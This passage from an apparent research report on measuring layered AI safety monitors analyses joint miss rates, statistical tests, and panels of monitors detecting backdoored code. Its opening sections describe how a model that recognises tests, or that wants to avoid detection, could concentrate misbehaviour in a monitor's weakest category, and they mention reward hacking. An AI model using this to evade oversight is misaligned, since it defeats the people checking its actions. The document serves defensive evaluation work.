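If a model holds back some bad acts when it recognises a test, the effect on a monitor's measured miss rate depends on which acts it holds back. Suppose a model unaware of being tested commits 100 blatant acts and 100 carefully hidden ones, and the monitor misses 2% of the blatant acts and 30% of the hidden ones. Its miss rate is 16%. If the model recognises some of the tests and leaves out 80 of the hidden acts, the same monitor misses 8 of the remaining 120, or about 7%. If the model leaves out 80 of the blatant acts instead, the miss rate rises to about 25%. Leaving out hidden acts seems more likely, since a model that thinks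 about who is watching is probably also the one that would hide its acts carefully, but nobody has measured this directly.

### When misbehaviour concentrates in the gaps

A miss rate over a test set is a weighted average. If category $i$ makes up a share $q_i$ of the bad cases and the layers miss a fraction $m_i$ of that category, the overall miss rate is

$$M = \sum_i q_i\, m_i$$

Researchers choose the shares when they assemble the test set. In real use, the shares depend on what the model does.

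Suppose a test set contains ten categories of misbehaviour in equal numbers, and the layers miss 2% of the cases in nine of them and 60% in the tenth. The average miss rate on the test set is 7.8%. The table shows how the real miss rate rises as more of the real misbehaviour falls in the tenth category.

| Share of bad acts in the tenth category | Miss rate |
|---|---|
| 10% (as in the test set) | 7.8% |
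| 25% | 16.5% |
| 50% | 31% |
| 100% | 60% |

If every attempt falls in the tenth category, the relevant rate is 60%, however good the results in the other nine. The relative difference grows with repetition. If each attempt has an independent 7.8% chance of escaping notice, five attempts will all escape notice about three times in a million. At 60%, all five will escape notice about 8% of the time.

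An agent that wants to avoid detection has a reason to concentrate its misbehaviour in the tenth category, but there is no reason to expect accidents to concentrate there. OscarD (2025) argues in *When is defense in depth unhelpful?* that, in layered defences generally, an intelligent adversary can aim at the weakest point of each layer, unlike a natural hazard.

An agent may not know where the weak points are, however. A model doesn't normally see its monitor's error rates, and OpenAI notes that models' reasoning about oversight can be mistaken. When the company checked samples of real traffic from ChatGPT and its coding agent, it confirmed a few cases of reasoning about oversight or grading, but none showed awareness of the deployment environment. This is a good reason not to treat 60% as the expected miss rate for today's models. It doesn't bring the rate back to 7.8%, though, because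 even an agent that knows nothing about the monitor doesn't spread its misbehaviour evenly over ten categories that researchers chose. The share in each category depends on the agent's tasks and habits. If most of its work is the kind in which the tenth category arises, most of its misbehaviour will fall in that category.

Developers can also create the concentration themselves, even if the model has no information about the monitor. OpenAI points out that developers turn misbehaviour caught in deployment into new tests, then improve their models against those tests. Suppose a model starts with equal numbers of bad acts in the ten categories, and training reduces each category in proportion to how often the layers catch it. Out of 1,000 bad acts, the 78 that the layers missed remain, and 60 of those are in the tenth category. The model now misbehaves far less, but 77% of its remaining misbehaviour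 is in the category that the layers catch least often, so the layers' miss rate has risen from 7.8% to about 47%.

### More informative test cases

Developers should report the miss rate of the worst category as well as the average. Google DeepMind's cyberattack probe had a low overall error but a high miss rate on rewritten attacks. The worst category needs enough test cases, because the highest of several noisy estimates is usually too high. If the layers miss 10% of cases in every category and each of ten categories has 20 test cases, at least one category will show a miss rate of 20% or more about three quarters of the time. Testing the apparent worst category again on fresh cases removes this bias.

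The ten categories are also only the ones that somebody thought of. To estimate how well the layers catch an unfamiliar kind of misbehaviour, developers can hold out a whole category while they train the probe, write the reviewer's instructions and set the thresholds, and then test on it. Repeating this for each category gives miss rates for kinds of misbehaviour that were new to the layers. Random splits within a category don't measure this. In the Liars' Bench tests, probes did much better on a dataset when they had trained on part of it.

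Testing on held-out categories can miss serious gaps, however many cases each category contains. If one in ten kinds of misbehaviour exposes a serious gap, a test set with ten randomly chosen kinds will include none of these about 35% of the time. With 30 kinds, this falls to about 4%.

Naturally occurring misbehaviour avoids the problems of planting, but the way developers find it can bias the estimate. If they collect incidents from a reviewer's own alerts, the reviewer's miss rate on them is zero by construction. Incidents found in other ways, such as through a user's complaint or an outside company's logs, are more informative. OpenAI's replay of the Hugging Face break-out tested monitors on a real incident, but one incident isn't enough to estimate a rate.

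A developer can also produce natural cases before release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next reply. The new models treated these conversations as tests about as rarely as they did real traffic. Graders looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the resulting forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. One GPT-5.4 forecast was much less accurate: the simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies of "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking that first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the real figure was 35.2. Most of the largest errors seem to have come from differences between the simulated environment and the real one, such as tools that didn't behave as they do in production.

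Williams and colleagues were forecasting how common misbehaviour would be, but developers could run their probes and reviewers on the same bad replies to estimate a miss rate. The graders that pick out those replies also make mistakes, and the estimate leaves out any bad replies they overlook. If a behaviour occurs in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, collecting 100 examples takes almost six million simulated replies. Planted cases will therefore remain necessary for the rarest and most serious acts, and a smaller set of natural cases can show whether planted cases of the more common kinds are easier to catch than natural ones.

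Developers have to repeat these measurements whenever the model changes, since a new version may be better at recognising the old tests. Li and colleagues recommend reporting how recognisable a test is along with its results, which would show whether a lower rate of misbehaviour coincides with easier recognition. The new version should also generate its own bad cases, because running the layers again on old transcripts only measures how well they catch the old model.

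## Testing whether layers miss the same cases

Developers can use planted cases they trust to test whether two layers miss the same ones. They run every layer on every case and record each verdict separately, which statisticians call a crossed design. A case the probe catches still goes to the reviewer, even if the reviewer would never receive it in normal operation.

Suppose developers run a probe and a reviewer on 1,000 planted cases.

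| | Reviewer misses | Reviewer catches | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe misses | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Probe catches | 50 | 850 | 900 |
| Total | 80 | 920 | 1,000 |

The reviewer misses 8% of cases overall, but it misses 30% of the 100 cases that the probe misses and 5.6% of those the probe catches. So 30 cases get past both layers, whereas only 8 would if the misses were independent.

Separate test sets give only the totals, which fit any number of joint misses from 0 to 80. Larger test sets would make the totals more precise without narrowing that range much. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) also distinguishes between two safeguards having the same weaknesses when tested separately and failing on the same input. Logs from a cascade don't help either, because the reviewer reads only what the probe flagged, so the logs have no data for the top row of the table, the cases the probe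 missed.

Knight and Leveson used this design to test software decades ago. They ran 27 versions of a program on the same million inputs, as Butler and Finelli recount in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. The versions failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, and they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

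In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) tested whether monitors for AI agents miss the same actions. The test set included 560 agent actions that should be blocked, and the layers were a set of 174 text-matching rules and four language models acting as judges. Two of the judges each missed 10.5% of the actions. If their misses were independent, 1.1% of the actions would have got past both, but 5.2% did. The rules alone missed 13.4%, but only 1.3% got past both the rules and one of these two judges, close to the 1.4% expected under independence. Testing each layer separately would therefore have favoured pairing the two judges, even though pairing that judge with the rules let fewer actions through.

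### Running the experiment

The test should give every layer the input it would have in deployment. Yang's 560 actions came with descriptions written by people, and 126 of the descriptions contained a word that gave the answer away. Yang hid the descriptions from the judges, because reading the same giveaway could make them agree for a reason that wouldn't exist in deployment.

Developers also have to decide what counts as a miss before they count joint misses. Yang's layers could refer an action to a person instead of blocking it, and one judge did so for 47 of the 560 actions. If a referral counts as a catch, this judge has a miss rate of 1.4%, and its misses correlate with those of the other judges at 0.15 to 0.25. Its miss rate rises to 9.8% if a referral counts as a miss, and the correlations are then all at least 0.33. The right choice depends on whether anyone will read the referrals.

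A layer can change while the experiment is running. For one judge, the provider answered 50 of 112 batches with a different version of the model than Yang had requested. In 36 of these, the only sign was a field that named the model. The substitutions affected 79% of the actions to be blocked in one of Yang's three collections and 32% in another, so a difference in overlap between those collections might be due to the change of model.

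Testers should also run the layers on harmless cases, because two layers together usually raise more false alarms than one. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, ran seven monitors on the same harmful requests, with each threshold set for a 1% false alarm rate. Of 344 requests that the protected model would answer in some form, the best single monitor let 153 through and the best pair let 108 through. Most of the pair's apparent advantage came from its higher false alarm rate, which was 1.8%. At that rate, the best single monitor let only 116 through.

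If developers record every layer's verdict on each case, they can count how many cases a new layer catches that all the others miss. Yang added a pack of rules for cloud services, which cut the rules' miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%. In any group of three judges, at least one had already caught each of the additional actions, so the pack did not lower the miss rate of a stack that combined three judges with the rules.

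### Is the overlap larger than chance?

Thirty joint misses where independence predicts 8 could in principle be bad luck. Fisher's exact test calculates how likely that is. It takes the totals as given, with 100 misses for the probe and 80 for the reviewer. If the misses are independent, the reviewer's 80 misses are a random draw from the 1,000 cases, and the probability that exactly $k$ of them fall among the probe's 100 is

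$$P(k) = \frac{\binom{100}{k}\binom{900}{80-k}}{\binom{1000}{80}}$$

Adding this up for 30 and every larger number gives the test's *p-value*, about three in a trillion.

Five layers form ten pairs. If all ten were independent and an analyst tested each at the usual 5% level, at least one would look dependent about 40% of the time. Yang therefore used Holm's correction, which compares the smallest p-value with a tenth of 5%, the next smallest with a ninth of 5%, and so on. All six pairs of judges still showed significant dependence, but none of the four pairs that combined the rules with a judge did.

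A tiny p-value shows that an overlap is real, but not how large it is. For that, analysts often use the *odds ratio*:

$$\text{OR} = \frac{30 \times 850}{70 \times 50} \approx 7.3$$

The odds that the reviewer misses a case are 30 to 70 if the probe missed it and 50 to 850 if the probe caught it, and 7.3 is the ratio between them. Independent layers have a ratio of 1. The usual 95% confidence interval comes from the logarithm of the ratio,

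$$\ln(\text{OR}) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{30}+\tfrac{1}{70}+\tfrac{1}{50}+\tfrac{1}{850}}$$

and here it runs from 4.4 to 12.2. The correlation in the same table is about 0.27. The odds ratio can take any positive value whatever the miss rates are, while the largest possible correlation depends on them, so the odds ratio is easier to compare between pairs.

Yang also expresses the overlap as a number of layers. If $P$ is the joint miss rate and $g$ the geometric mean of the separate miss rates, then

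$$n = \frac{\ln P}{\ln g}$$

is the number of independent layers, each with miss rate $g$, that would let the same share of cases through. In the table, $g$ is 8.9% and $n$ is about 1.45, so the two layers do the work of about one and a half. Complete overlap would give 1.05 rather than 1, because the miss rates differ slightly. When they differ a lot this minimum can be much higher, and Yang reports it next to every value of $n$.

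The odds ratio for a whole test set can differ from the ratio within each kind of case. The Mantel–Haenszel method combines the tables for the separate kinds into a single ratio,

$$\text{OR}_{\text{MH}} = \frac{\sum_i a_i d_i / n_i}{\sum_i b_i c_i / n_i}$$

where, for kind $i$, both layers miss $a_i$ cases, both catch $d_i$, only one of them misses $b_i$ and only the other misses $c_i$, out of $n_i$. For the rules and one judge, Yang's ratio over all the actions was 0.86, which suggests slightly less overlap than chance. Within the three collections, the combined ratio was 2.18. The figure of 0.86 mixes a collection in which the rules missed 53% of the actions with two in which they missed about 6%.

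The table for the whole test set is the right one for estimating the combined miss rate, provided that real misbehaviour has the same mixture of kinds as the test set. The ratio within each kind is more useful for working out why the layers miss the same cases.

### Three or more layers

With three layers, each case falls into one of eight cells, according to which layers missed it. A *log-linear model* writes the logarithm of the expected count in each cell as a sum of terms:

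$$\ln m_{ijk} = u + u^A_i + u^B_j + u^C_k + u^{AB}_{ij} + u^{AC}_{ik} + u^{BC}_{jk} + u^{ABC}_{ijk}$$

Each of $i$, $j$ and $k$ records whether layer A, B or C missed the case. The terms with one letter account for the layers' separate miss rates, and those with two letters allow pairs of layers to overlap. The last term allows the overlap between A and B to depend on whether C also missed the case. Analysts leave out a term, fit the model again and measure how far the fitted counts $E$ are from the observed counts $O$:

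$$G^2 = 2\sum O \ln\frac{O}{E}$$

If they leave out only the last term, a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level.

Fisher's test does not detect the shared blind spot in the earlier example, where three layers each miss 200 of 1,000 cases and all three miss the same 40. This is because each pair of layers shares exactly as many misses as independence predicts. But the model without the last term predicts that only 8 cases get past all three layers, and $G^2$ is 281.

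A log-linear model can't make up for a lack of data, though. Only 2 of 560 actions got past all five of Yang's layers, so the experiment provides very little evidence about the terms that involve all five.

### Cases that come in families

These calculations treat every case as independent evidence, but researchers often write one template and vary the details, or collect many transcripts of one planted behaviour. Suppose the 1,000 cases are ten versions each of 100 templates, and each layer either catches or misses all ten versions of a template. Then the probe missed 10 templates, the reviewer missed 8, and both missed the same 3.

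| | 1,000 separate cases | 100 templates |
|---|---|---|
| Joint misses | 30 | 3 |
| Fisher's p-value | 3 in a trillion | 3 in 100 |
| 95% interval for the odds ratio | 4.4 to 12.2 | 1.4 to 37 |
| 95% interval for the joint miss rate | 2.0% to 4.3% | 0.6% to 8.5% |

Real layers usually fall in between, because their verdicts differ on some versions. Analysts don't have to guess where if they keep each template's versions together. To get a confidence interval, they can draw 100 templates at random with replacement, take all ten versions of each, recalculate the odds ratio, and repeat this thousands of times. To test independence, they can shuffle the reviewer's verdicts among the templates, moving each template's ten verdicts as a set, and count how often the shuffled data contain at least 30 joint misses. Karne had three versions of each request and resampled whole requests for this reason.

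When a study compares many pairs of monitors, pairs that share a monitor are not independent. Jha (2026), in *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity*, scored 24 language models on how well they spotted deliberate backdoors in the same code samples, and tested whether a pair detects more when its members come from different model families. The 24 monitors form 276 pairs, but each monitor belongs to 23 of them. An analysis that treated the comparisons as independent found that mixed-family pairs did slightly worse, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. Jha then randomly reassigned the family labels among whole monitors and got a p-value of 0.13, so the apparent effect could easily have been chance.

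For a claim about behaviours outside the test set, developers should resample whole behaviours, even if each behaviour has many templates.

### When the test finds no dependence

If the developers had tested only 100 cases, of which the probe missed 10, the reviewer missed 8 and both missed 2, Fisher's p-value would be 0.18, which isn't significant. The odds ratio would be 3.5, with a 95% interval from about 0.6 to 20. These data are consistent with independence, but also with a much stronger overlap than the one in the 1,000-case table. In Jha's words, "a null is a statement about power", where power is the experiment's ability to detect an effect of a given size. For Yang's rules and judges, for example, all four odds ratios within collections were above 1, from 1.74 to 3.96, but none was significant.

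An *equivalence test* reverses the burden of proof. Before looking at the data, developers choose a range of odds ratios close enough to 1 for their purpose, such as 0.5 to 2. They conclude that the layers are close to independent only if the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside that range. (The level is 90% because the procedure amounts to two one-sided tests at 5%.)

Yang preregistered this range for the rules and judges, and none of the four pairs passed. The widest interval ran from 0.31 to 10.02. Three of the pairs had so few joint misses that their intervals would have been too wide even around a ratio of exactly 1. Yang concluded that "Independence was not established", although the estimated correlations were all close to zero.

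An equivalence test can be useless if its range is too wide. Yang had preregistered a second criterion, a correlation between −0.30 and 0.30. All four pairs met it, but so did a pair of judges with an odds ratio of 8.5, so Yang discarded the criterion because it didn't distinguish dependent layers from independent ones. The layers in the 1,000-case table would also meet it, with a correlation of 0.27, even though they share nearly four times as many misses as expected under independence.

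For a safety claim about layers in parallel, only the upper end of the interval matters, because an overlap smaller than chance does no harm. If the odds ratio is at most 2, the joint miss rate is at most twice the product of the separate rates. With miss rates of 10% and 8%, the joint rate is then at most 1.4%, compared with 0.8% under independence. But even if the layers are independent, developers would need about 2,700 cases for an 80% chance of passing the equivalence test with a range of 0.5 to 2.

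### How many cases a small joint miss rate takes

Developers who only want the combined miss rate don't have to settle whether the layers are independent. They can count joint misses and put a limit on their rate directly. If each of $n$ independent cases has probability $p$ of getting past both layers, the chance of seeing no joint miss is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for $p$ gives the upper limit at 95% confidence:

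$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

This is the *rule of three*. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons reporting on more than 30 patients without complications. Under this rule, a limit of 0.1% requires about 3,000 independent cases with no joint miss. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* recommends a formula that allows other confidence levels. At 99%, the 3 becomes 4.6, and the same limit requires 4,600 cases.

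If some cases do get past both layers, the exact binomial limit takes the place of the rule. With $k$ joint misses, it is the value of $p$ at which $k$ or fewer would occur only 5% of the time:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}p^i(1-p)^{n-i} = 0.05$$

| Joint misses | Upper limit at 95% confidence | Cases needed for a limit of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 6,300 |

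A plan to test exactly 3,000 cases will often fail even when the layers are good enough. If the true joint miss rate is 0.05%, half the limit, at least one joint miss will turn up 78% of the time.

The rule of three gives an upper limit rather than an estimate. Drug regulators use it to assign frequencies to some side effects that nobody saw in trials, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that this can make the side effects look more common than they are. The rule also applies to subgroups, but their limits are higher because each contains fewer cases. If the 3,000 cases are split equally among ten categories, the limit for each category is 1%.

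In one of Yang's collections, which has 129 actions, no judge missed an action that the rules also missed. This gives an upper limit of 2.3% on the rate at which both miss the same action. It is weak evidence about overlap because the rules missed only eight actions. A judge that generally misses a quarter of the actions that the rules miss would still catch all eight about 10% of the time.

Multiplying separately estimated miss rates requires far fewer test cases, but only because it assumes that the layers miss cases independently. If one layer misses none of 95 cases and the other misses none of another 95, each miss rate has an upper limit of about 3.2%, and the product is 0.1%. This takes 190 cases instead of 3,000, but neither test set contains any evidence of independence.

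Butler and Finelli show how much an estimate can depend on assuming that errors are independent. In their example, three programs vote once a second, so the system fails when at least two make an error on the same input. If each program makes an error once in a million runs and the errors are independent, the chance of a system failure in an hour is about one in 100 million. Without independence, the same error rates mean the chance could be anywhere from zero to about 1%.

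A false assumption of independence can also go undetected through a lot of testing. Butler and Finelli considered programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours but fail together once in ten million hours, a thousand times as often as independence predicts. A century of testing would probably show no joint failures. They concluded that testing can't demonstrate the reliability that aircraft control requires, around one failure in a billion hours. A joint miss rate of 0.1% per case is a much less demanding target, and developers can test for it directly.

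### Testing on one layer's misses

In the 1,000-case table, the probe caught 900 cases, and none of them can be a joint miss. Developers who only want the joint miss rate can therefore run the reviewer on the other 100. The estimate is the same as before:

$$\frac{100}{1000} \times \frac{30}{100} = 3\%$$

This helps most when the second layer is expensive, such as a human reviewer. Suppose developers want to show a joint miss rate of at most 0.1%, and their probe misses 10% of cases. They run the probe on 3,000 planted cases and send only the 300 or so it misses to the reviewer. If the reviewer catches them all, no case has got past both layers, and the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3/3,000, or 0.1%. The developers still have to write 3,000 cases, but the reviewer checks only about a tenth of them.

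They can add a third layer in the same way. If a human responder misses 15 of the 30 cases that got past both the probe and the reviewer, the conditional miss rate is 50%, but the exact 95% interval runs from 31% to 69%.

The shortcut can't show whether the layers are dependent, because it leaves the second row of the table empty. Developers can fill in that row with a random sample of the cases that the probe caught. Suppose the reviewer also reads 100 of those 900 and misses six. Each sampled case represents nine, so the estimate of the reviewer's overall miss rate is

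$$\frac{30 + 9 \times 6}{1000} = 8.4\%$$

Without the weights, the estimated miss rate would be 36 in 200, or 18%, more than twice the true rate. In general, each case's weight is one divided by its probability of selection. The weights cancel in the odds ratio, so it can be calculated without them as $(30 \times 94)/(70 \times 6)$, or about 6.7. Its 95% interval, 2.6 to 17, is wider than with all 1,000 cases because the second row now contains only six misses.

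Developers may also write additional cases of the kinds that the probe tends to miss. They then have to restore the original proportions. If kind $i$ makes up a share $q_i$ of all bad cases, the probe misses a fraction $a_i$ of that kind, and the reviewer misses a fraction $b_i$ of what the probe missed, the joint miss rate is

$$P(\text{both miss}) = \sum_i q_i\,a_i\,b_i$$

Suppose the 1,000 cases consist of 200 deceptions, of which the probe misses 80, and 800 unauthorised actions, of which it misses 20. Developers write more cases until they have 200 probe misses of each kind. The reviewer misses 50 of these deceptions and 100 of these unauthorised actions, or 150 of the 400 in total (37.5%). But deceptions make up four fifths of the probe's misses in the original set, so the reviewer's conditional miss rate for that set is $0.8 \times 25\% + 0.2 \times 50\% = 30\%$. The joint miss rate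 is again $10\% \times 30\% = 3\%$.

The new cases should be representative of the probe's misses of that kind. If developers produce all 200 by lightly editing five known misses, they have five blocks of related cases rather than 200 independent ones. Changing the probe's threshold also changes which cases count as misses. A looser threshold, which flags more cases, leaves only misses that the reviewer has already read, but a stricter one adds misses that the reviewer also has to read.

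Developers who repair a layer after studying its misses need fresh cases to measure it again. When the team behind Yang's largest collection found an action that exposed a missing rule, they added the rule and kept the action in the collection. The rules' 6.1% miss rate on that collection reflects these repairs, so the rate may be higher for actions the team hadn't seen.

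## Why monitors miss the same cases, and how often they do

Layers can miss the same cases even if their developers never shared anything. Software engineers worked out why in the 1980s, when they tried to make critical systems safer by having several teams write the same program separately. Every version ran on the same input, and the system used the majority answer. Advocates of this method, called N-version programming, hoped that teams who never spoke to each other would make unrelated mistakes.

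### Some cases are hard for every layer

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) explains why separately written versions of a program still fail together. Applied to monitoring, the theory starts from *case difficulty*, $\theta(x)$, the probability that a layer of a given kind misses case $x$. If developers trained a thousand probes on different data and 300 missed a particular transcript, that transcript's difficulty for probes would be about 30%.

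Take two layers of the same kind, built separately. On any one case their misses are independent, so both miss case $x$ with probability $\theta(x)^2$. Averaging over all bad cases gives

$$P(\text{both miss}) = E[\theta^2] = \bigl(E[\theta]\bigr)^2 + \operatorname{Var}(\theta)$$

The first term is the product rule, and the second is the variance of case difficulty, which is zero only if every case is equally hard.

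Suppose that 90% of bad cases have a difficulty of 5% and the other 10%, the hard cases, have a difficulty of 55%. Each layer then misses 10% of cases on average. The product rule predicts that 1% get past two layers, but the real figure is 3.25%, because a case that the first layer misses is more likely to be hard. Hard cases make up 55% of the first layer's misses and 93% of the cases that both layers miss. A third layer of the same kind would miss about half of what gets past the first two.

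Improving the layers can increase the overlap between their misses. If engineers cut each layer's miss rate on easy cases from 5% to 0.5% but don't improve it on hard ones, each layer's overall miss rate falls from 10% to about 6%. The combined miss rate falls only from 3.25% to 3.03%, because nearly all the cases that got past both layers were hard ones. The second layer now misses 51% of the cases the first layer misses, up from 32.5%.

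The formula gives an average over all the pairs of monitors that developers might have built. A particular pair can overlap more or less than that, so the theory explains why overlap is likely but doesn't replace counting the cases that both monitors miss.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) describe the experiment that Butler and Finelli recount. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that uses radar data to determine whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted. The researchers then compared its results with those of a 28th program that had already passed several million tests.

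Six versions never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of inputs. Two or more versions failed together on 1,255 of the million inputs. If the failures were independent, the separate failure rates would imply about 127 such inputs. Eight versions failed together on two of the inputs.

The students' mistakes fit the idea of case difficulty. In a questionnaire, they named much the same parts of the problem as hardest. Using students from two universities didn't prevent shared faults, since every common fault in the preliminary analysis involved students from both. For example, more than one student overlooked one of the two ways in which three points can lie on a straight line. That fault made one version fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed whenever the second did.

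Versions that share a mistake don't always fail on the same inputs, though. Four students compared the cosines of angles where they should have compared the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases. This mistake made each of their versions fail between 71 and 206 times, but it made two or more fail on the same input only eight times.

Knight and Leveson also suggested that common faults may remain because compilers and tests catch one-off slips more easily than widespread misconceptions. This is compatible with the previous explanation. Monitors could end up with shared misses in a similar way if developers fix the misses that are easy to notice. Knight and Leveson's experiment covered one small program, and they concluded that extra versions may help less than independence predicts, not that they are useless. According to *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), later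 work by Hatton found that using several versions can usefully improve reliability even without independence.

### Different methods can be hard on different cases

Eckhardt and Lee's formula applies to two layers of one kind. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended it to different methods. If a case has difficulty $\theta_A(x)$ for one method and $\theta_B(x)$ for the other, then

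$$P(\text{both miss}) = p_A\,p_B + \operatorname{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B)$$

where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the average miss rates. A variance can't be negative, but a covariance can. In the example above, suppose the second layer also finds a tenth of the cases hard, but a different tenth. The combined miss rate is then 0.75%, which is *lower* than the 1% that independence predicts.

*The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* notes that a negative covariance seems unlikely in practice, and that otherwise Eckhardt and Lee's result is the worst case. It is the worst case because a covariance can't exceed the geometric mean of the two variances. So if two methods have the same average miss rate and the same spread of difficulty, one layer of each can't do worse on average than two layers of either.

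In AuditBench, the set of models with planted behaviours, the auditing agent failed on the models that defer to users in 47 of 64 runs with chat alone and in 23 of 64 when it also had Petri's summaries. On the models with the animal welfare behaviour, it failed in 4 runs with chat alone and 27 with the summaries added. Averaged over the two behaviours, each set-up failed in about 40% of runs. The table shows how often two runs would both fail, assuming that runs on the same behaviour are independent.

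| Two runs | Multiplying the average miss rates | Multiplying within each behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Both with chat alone | 15.9% | 27.2% |
| Both with Petri | 15.3% | 15.4% |
| One of each | 15.6% | 14.5% |

When both runs use chat alone, the second helps little, because almost all of the first run's failures are on one behaviour. The set-up with Petri fails about equally often on both behaviours, so the failures of two Petri runs overlap hardly more than chance would predict. When one run uses chat alone and the other uses Petri, the covariance between their failures is slightly negative.

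These two behaviours were chosen for their contrast, so they can't be used to estimate the average over all 14. The two set-ups also share the chat tools, and the four models with each behaviour may differ in difficulty, which would make runs on one behaviour less independent than assumed in the table.

Developers can also keep the same layer and vary its input. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) describes how Ammann and Knight reran the students' programs on slightly altered versions of inputs that had made them fail. The probability of a second failure ranged from 0 to 99%, depending on the fault. Giving a reviewer a reworded transcript would probably help just as unevenly. It could correct a miss that depended on one phrase, but not one caused by a wrong idea of what counts as misbehaviour.

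Littlewood and colleagues distinguish between differences in how versions are built, in the finished products, and in when those products fail. Only differences in when they fail lower the combined miss rate, and the other two kinds are at best a reason to expect such differences. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) describes an extreme case in which separate processes contributed nothing. Two ways of checking a satellite catalogue imported the same table of constants, so they could never disagree about a satellite's status code, and neither could detect an error in the table. Two reviewers with different underlying models but the same written definition of misbehaviour might similarly share an error.

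### Panels of AI monitors

Monitors also differ in how they are made if they come from different companies or are built on different models. Two experiments tested whether these differences make monitors fail on different cases. Both used deliberately backdoored programs, which pass the visible tests but fail on a hidden input.

The first, which Jha recounts, is by Koran and colleagues (2026) in *Ensemble monitoring for AI control*. They made 12 monitors from one model, GPT-4.1-mini, by varying the prompt and the finetuning. Of the diverse panels of five, 94.6% outperformed a single call to the stronger GPT-4.1 at about the same cost. The best diverse panel of three gained 2.4 times as much as a panel of three identical monitors. But the weakest monitors disagreed with the rest mainly because they were wrong more often, so panels selected purely for diversity did worse than random ones. The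 diverse panels of five also didn't consistently beat GPT-5.1, a much stronger single monitor.

All 12 monitors shared a base model, so the experiment didn't test monitors built on different models. Jha tested 24 open-weight monitors from nine lineages, or families of models with a common pretraining history, on 172 backdoored and 1,203 honest programs. He measured each monitor's skill as its average detection rate over false alarm rates from 0 to 10%. Scores ranged from 0.028 to 0.803, and guessing would give 0.05.

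Jha defined the agreement between two monitors as the correlation between their suspicion scores on the backdoored programs. Better monitors agreed more with the others, with a rank correlation of 0.84 between skill and average agreement. Part of this is a statistical effect, because a weak monitor's scores are mostly noise, which doesn't correlate with other scores. When Jha controlled for the spread of the scores, the correlation between skill and agreement was still 0.65.

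To explain the pattern, he wrote monitor $m$'s standardised score on program $i$ as

$$s_m(i) = \lambda_m\, d(i) + e_m(i)$$

Here $d(i)$ is the program's *detectability*, roughly the opposite of case difficulty. It is high if a backdoor is easy for monitors in general. The factor $\lambda_m$ measures how closely the monitor follows detectability, and $e_m(i)$ is its private error. If the errors are unrelated to detectability, the covariance of two monitors' scores is

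$$\operatorname{Cov}(s_m, s_n) = \lambda_m\lambda_n \operatorname{Var}(d) + \operatorname{Cov}(e_m, e_n)$$

Two monitors can therefore agree because both respond to the same obvious backdoors, or because they share quirks unrelated to how obvious a backdoor is. The difficulty model for separately built layers includes only the first cause.

For each pair of monitors, Jha estimated how detectable each program was from the average score of all the other monitors. The pair's shared response to detectability rose steeply with skill, while the agreement in their individual errors stayed flat. Skilled monitors agree more than weak ones because they rate the same backdoors as suspicious, whereas weak monitors make different mistakes.

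This also explains why average correlation, which Koran and colleagues used to choose diverse panels, is a poor guide. Jha averaged the scores of each pair of monitors and measured the gain over the better monitor alone. The table shows the rank correlation between this gain and each part of the agreement, across all pairs.

| Part of the agreement | Correlation with the panel's gain |
|---|---|
| Shared response to detectability | −0.25 |
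| Shared private error | +0.26 |
| Total agreement | +0.05 |

The two parts have opposite signs and nearly cancel out. This happened in seven of eight evaluations, which differed in the pool of monitors or in the model that wrote the backdoors. Jha doesn't explain what causes the signs. He tried the obvious fix of choosing panels by their private errors alone, but it didn't help. On new test data, the best single monitor scored 0.733, the best panel of three scored 0.723, and a panel of three chosen only for low agreement scored 0.068.

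Lineage made no measurable difference to detection, and its apparent effect on agreement shrank when Jha enlarged the pool of monitors. Among the first 22 monitors, same-lineage pairs agreed more than mixed pairs by 0.104 (p = 0.037). With two more monitors, the gap fell to 0.064 (p = 0.18). One of the additions was a competent monitor from a lineage that had previously had only weak ones, and it agreed with other competent monitors whatever their lineage. The original gap had partly reflected which lineages happened to contain the good monitors.

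The two experiments conflict less than they seem to, because a panel can beat an ordinary monitor and still be no better than a well-prompted one. Koran and colleagues compared panels with one baseline monitor, whereas Jha compared each panel with its own best member, which is a higher standard. In Jha's test of six prompt variants of one model, the best panel scored 0.226, which was 52% better than the baseline prompt's 0.149 but slightly below the best single prompt's 0.228.

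Neither result converts into a combined miss rate. Jha's panels average their scores, so a weak monitor can dilute a strong one's score. When layers run in parallel with fixed thresholds, adding a weak layer can't cancel another layer's alert, but it can add false alarms. Jha's correlations are also between scores rather than misses.

Jha lists other limits. He studied one kind of sabotage, in single programs, and no monitor had more than 32 billion parameters, so he tested nothing as large as the frontier models that developers can now use as reviewers. With one to six monitors per lineage, he could rule out a benefit from mixing lineages only if it exceeded about one extra backdoor caught in 128. The estimate of detectability fails when the monitors used to make it are weak, because their average score is then mostly noise.

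### Correlated errors on other tasks

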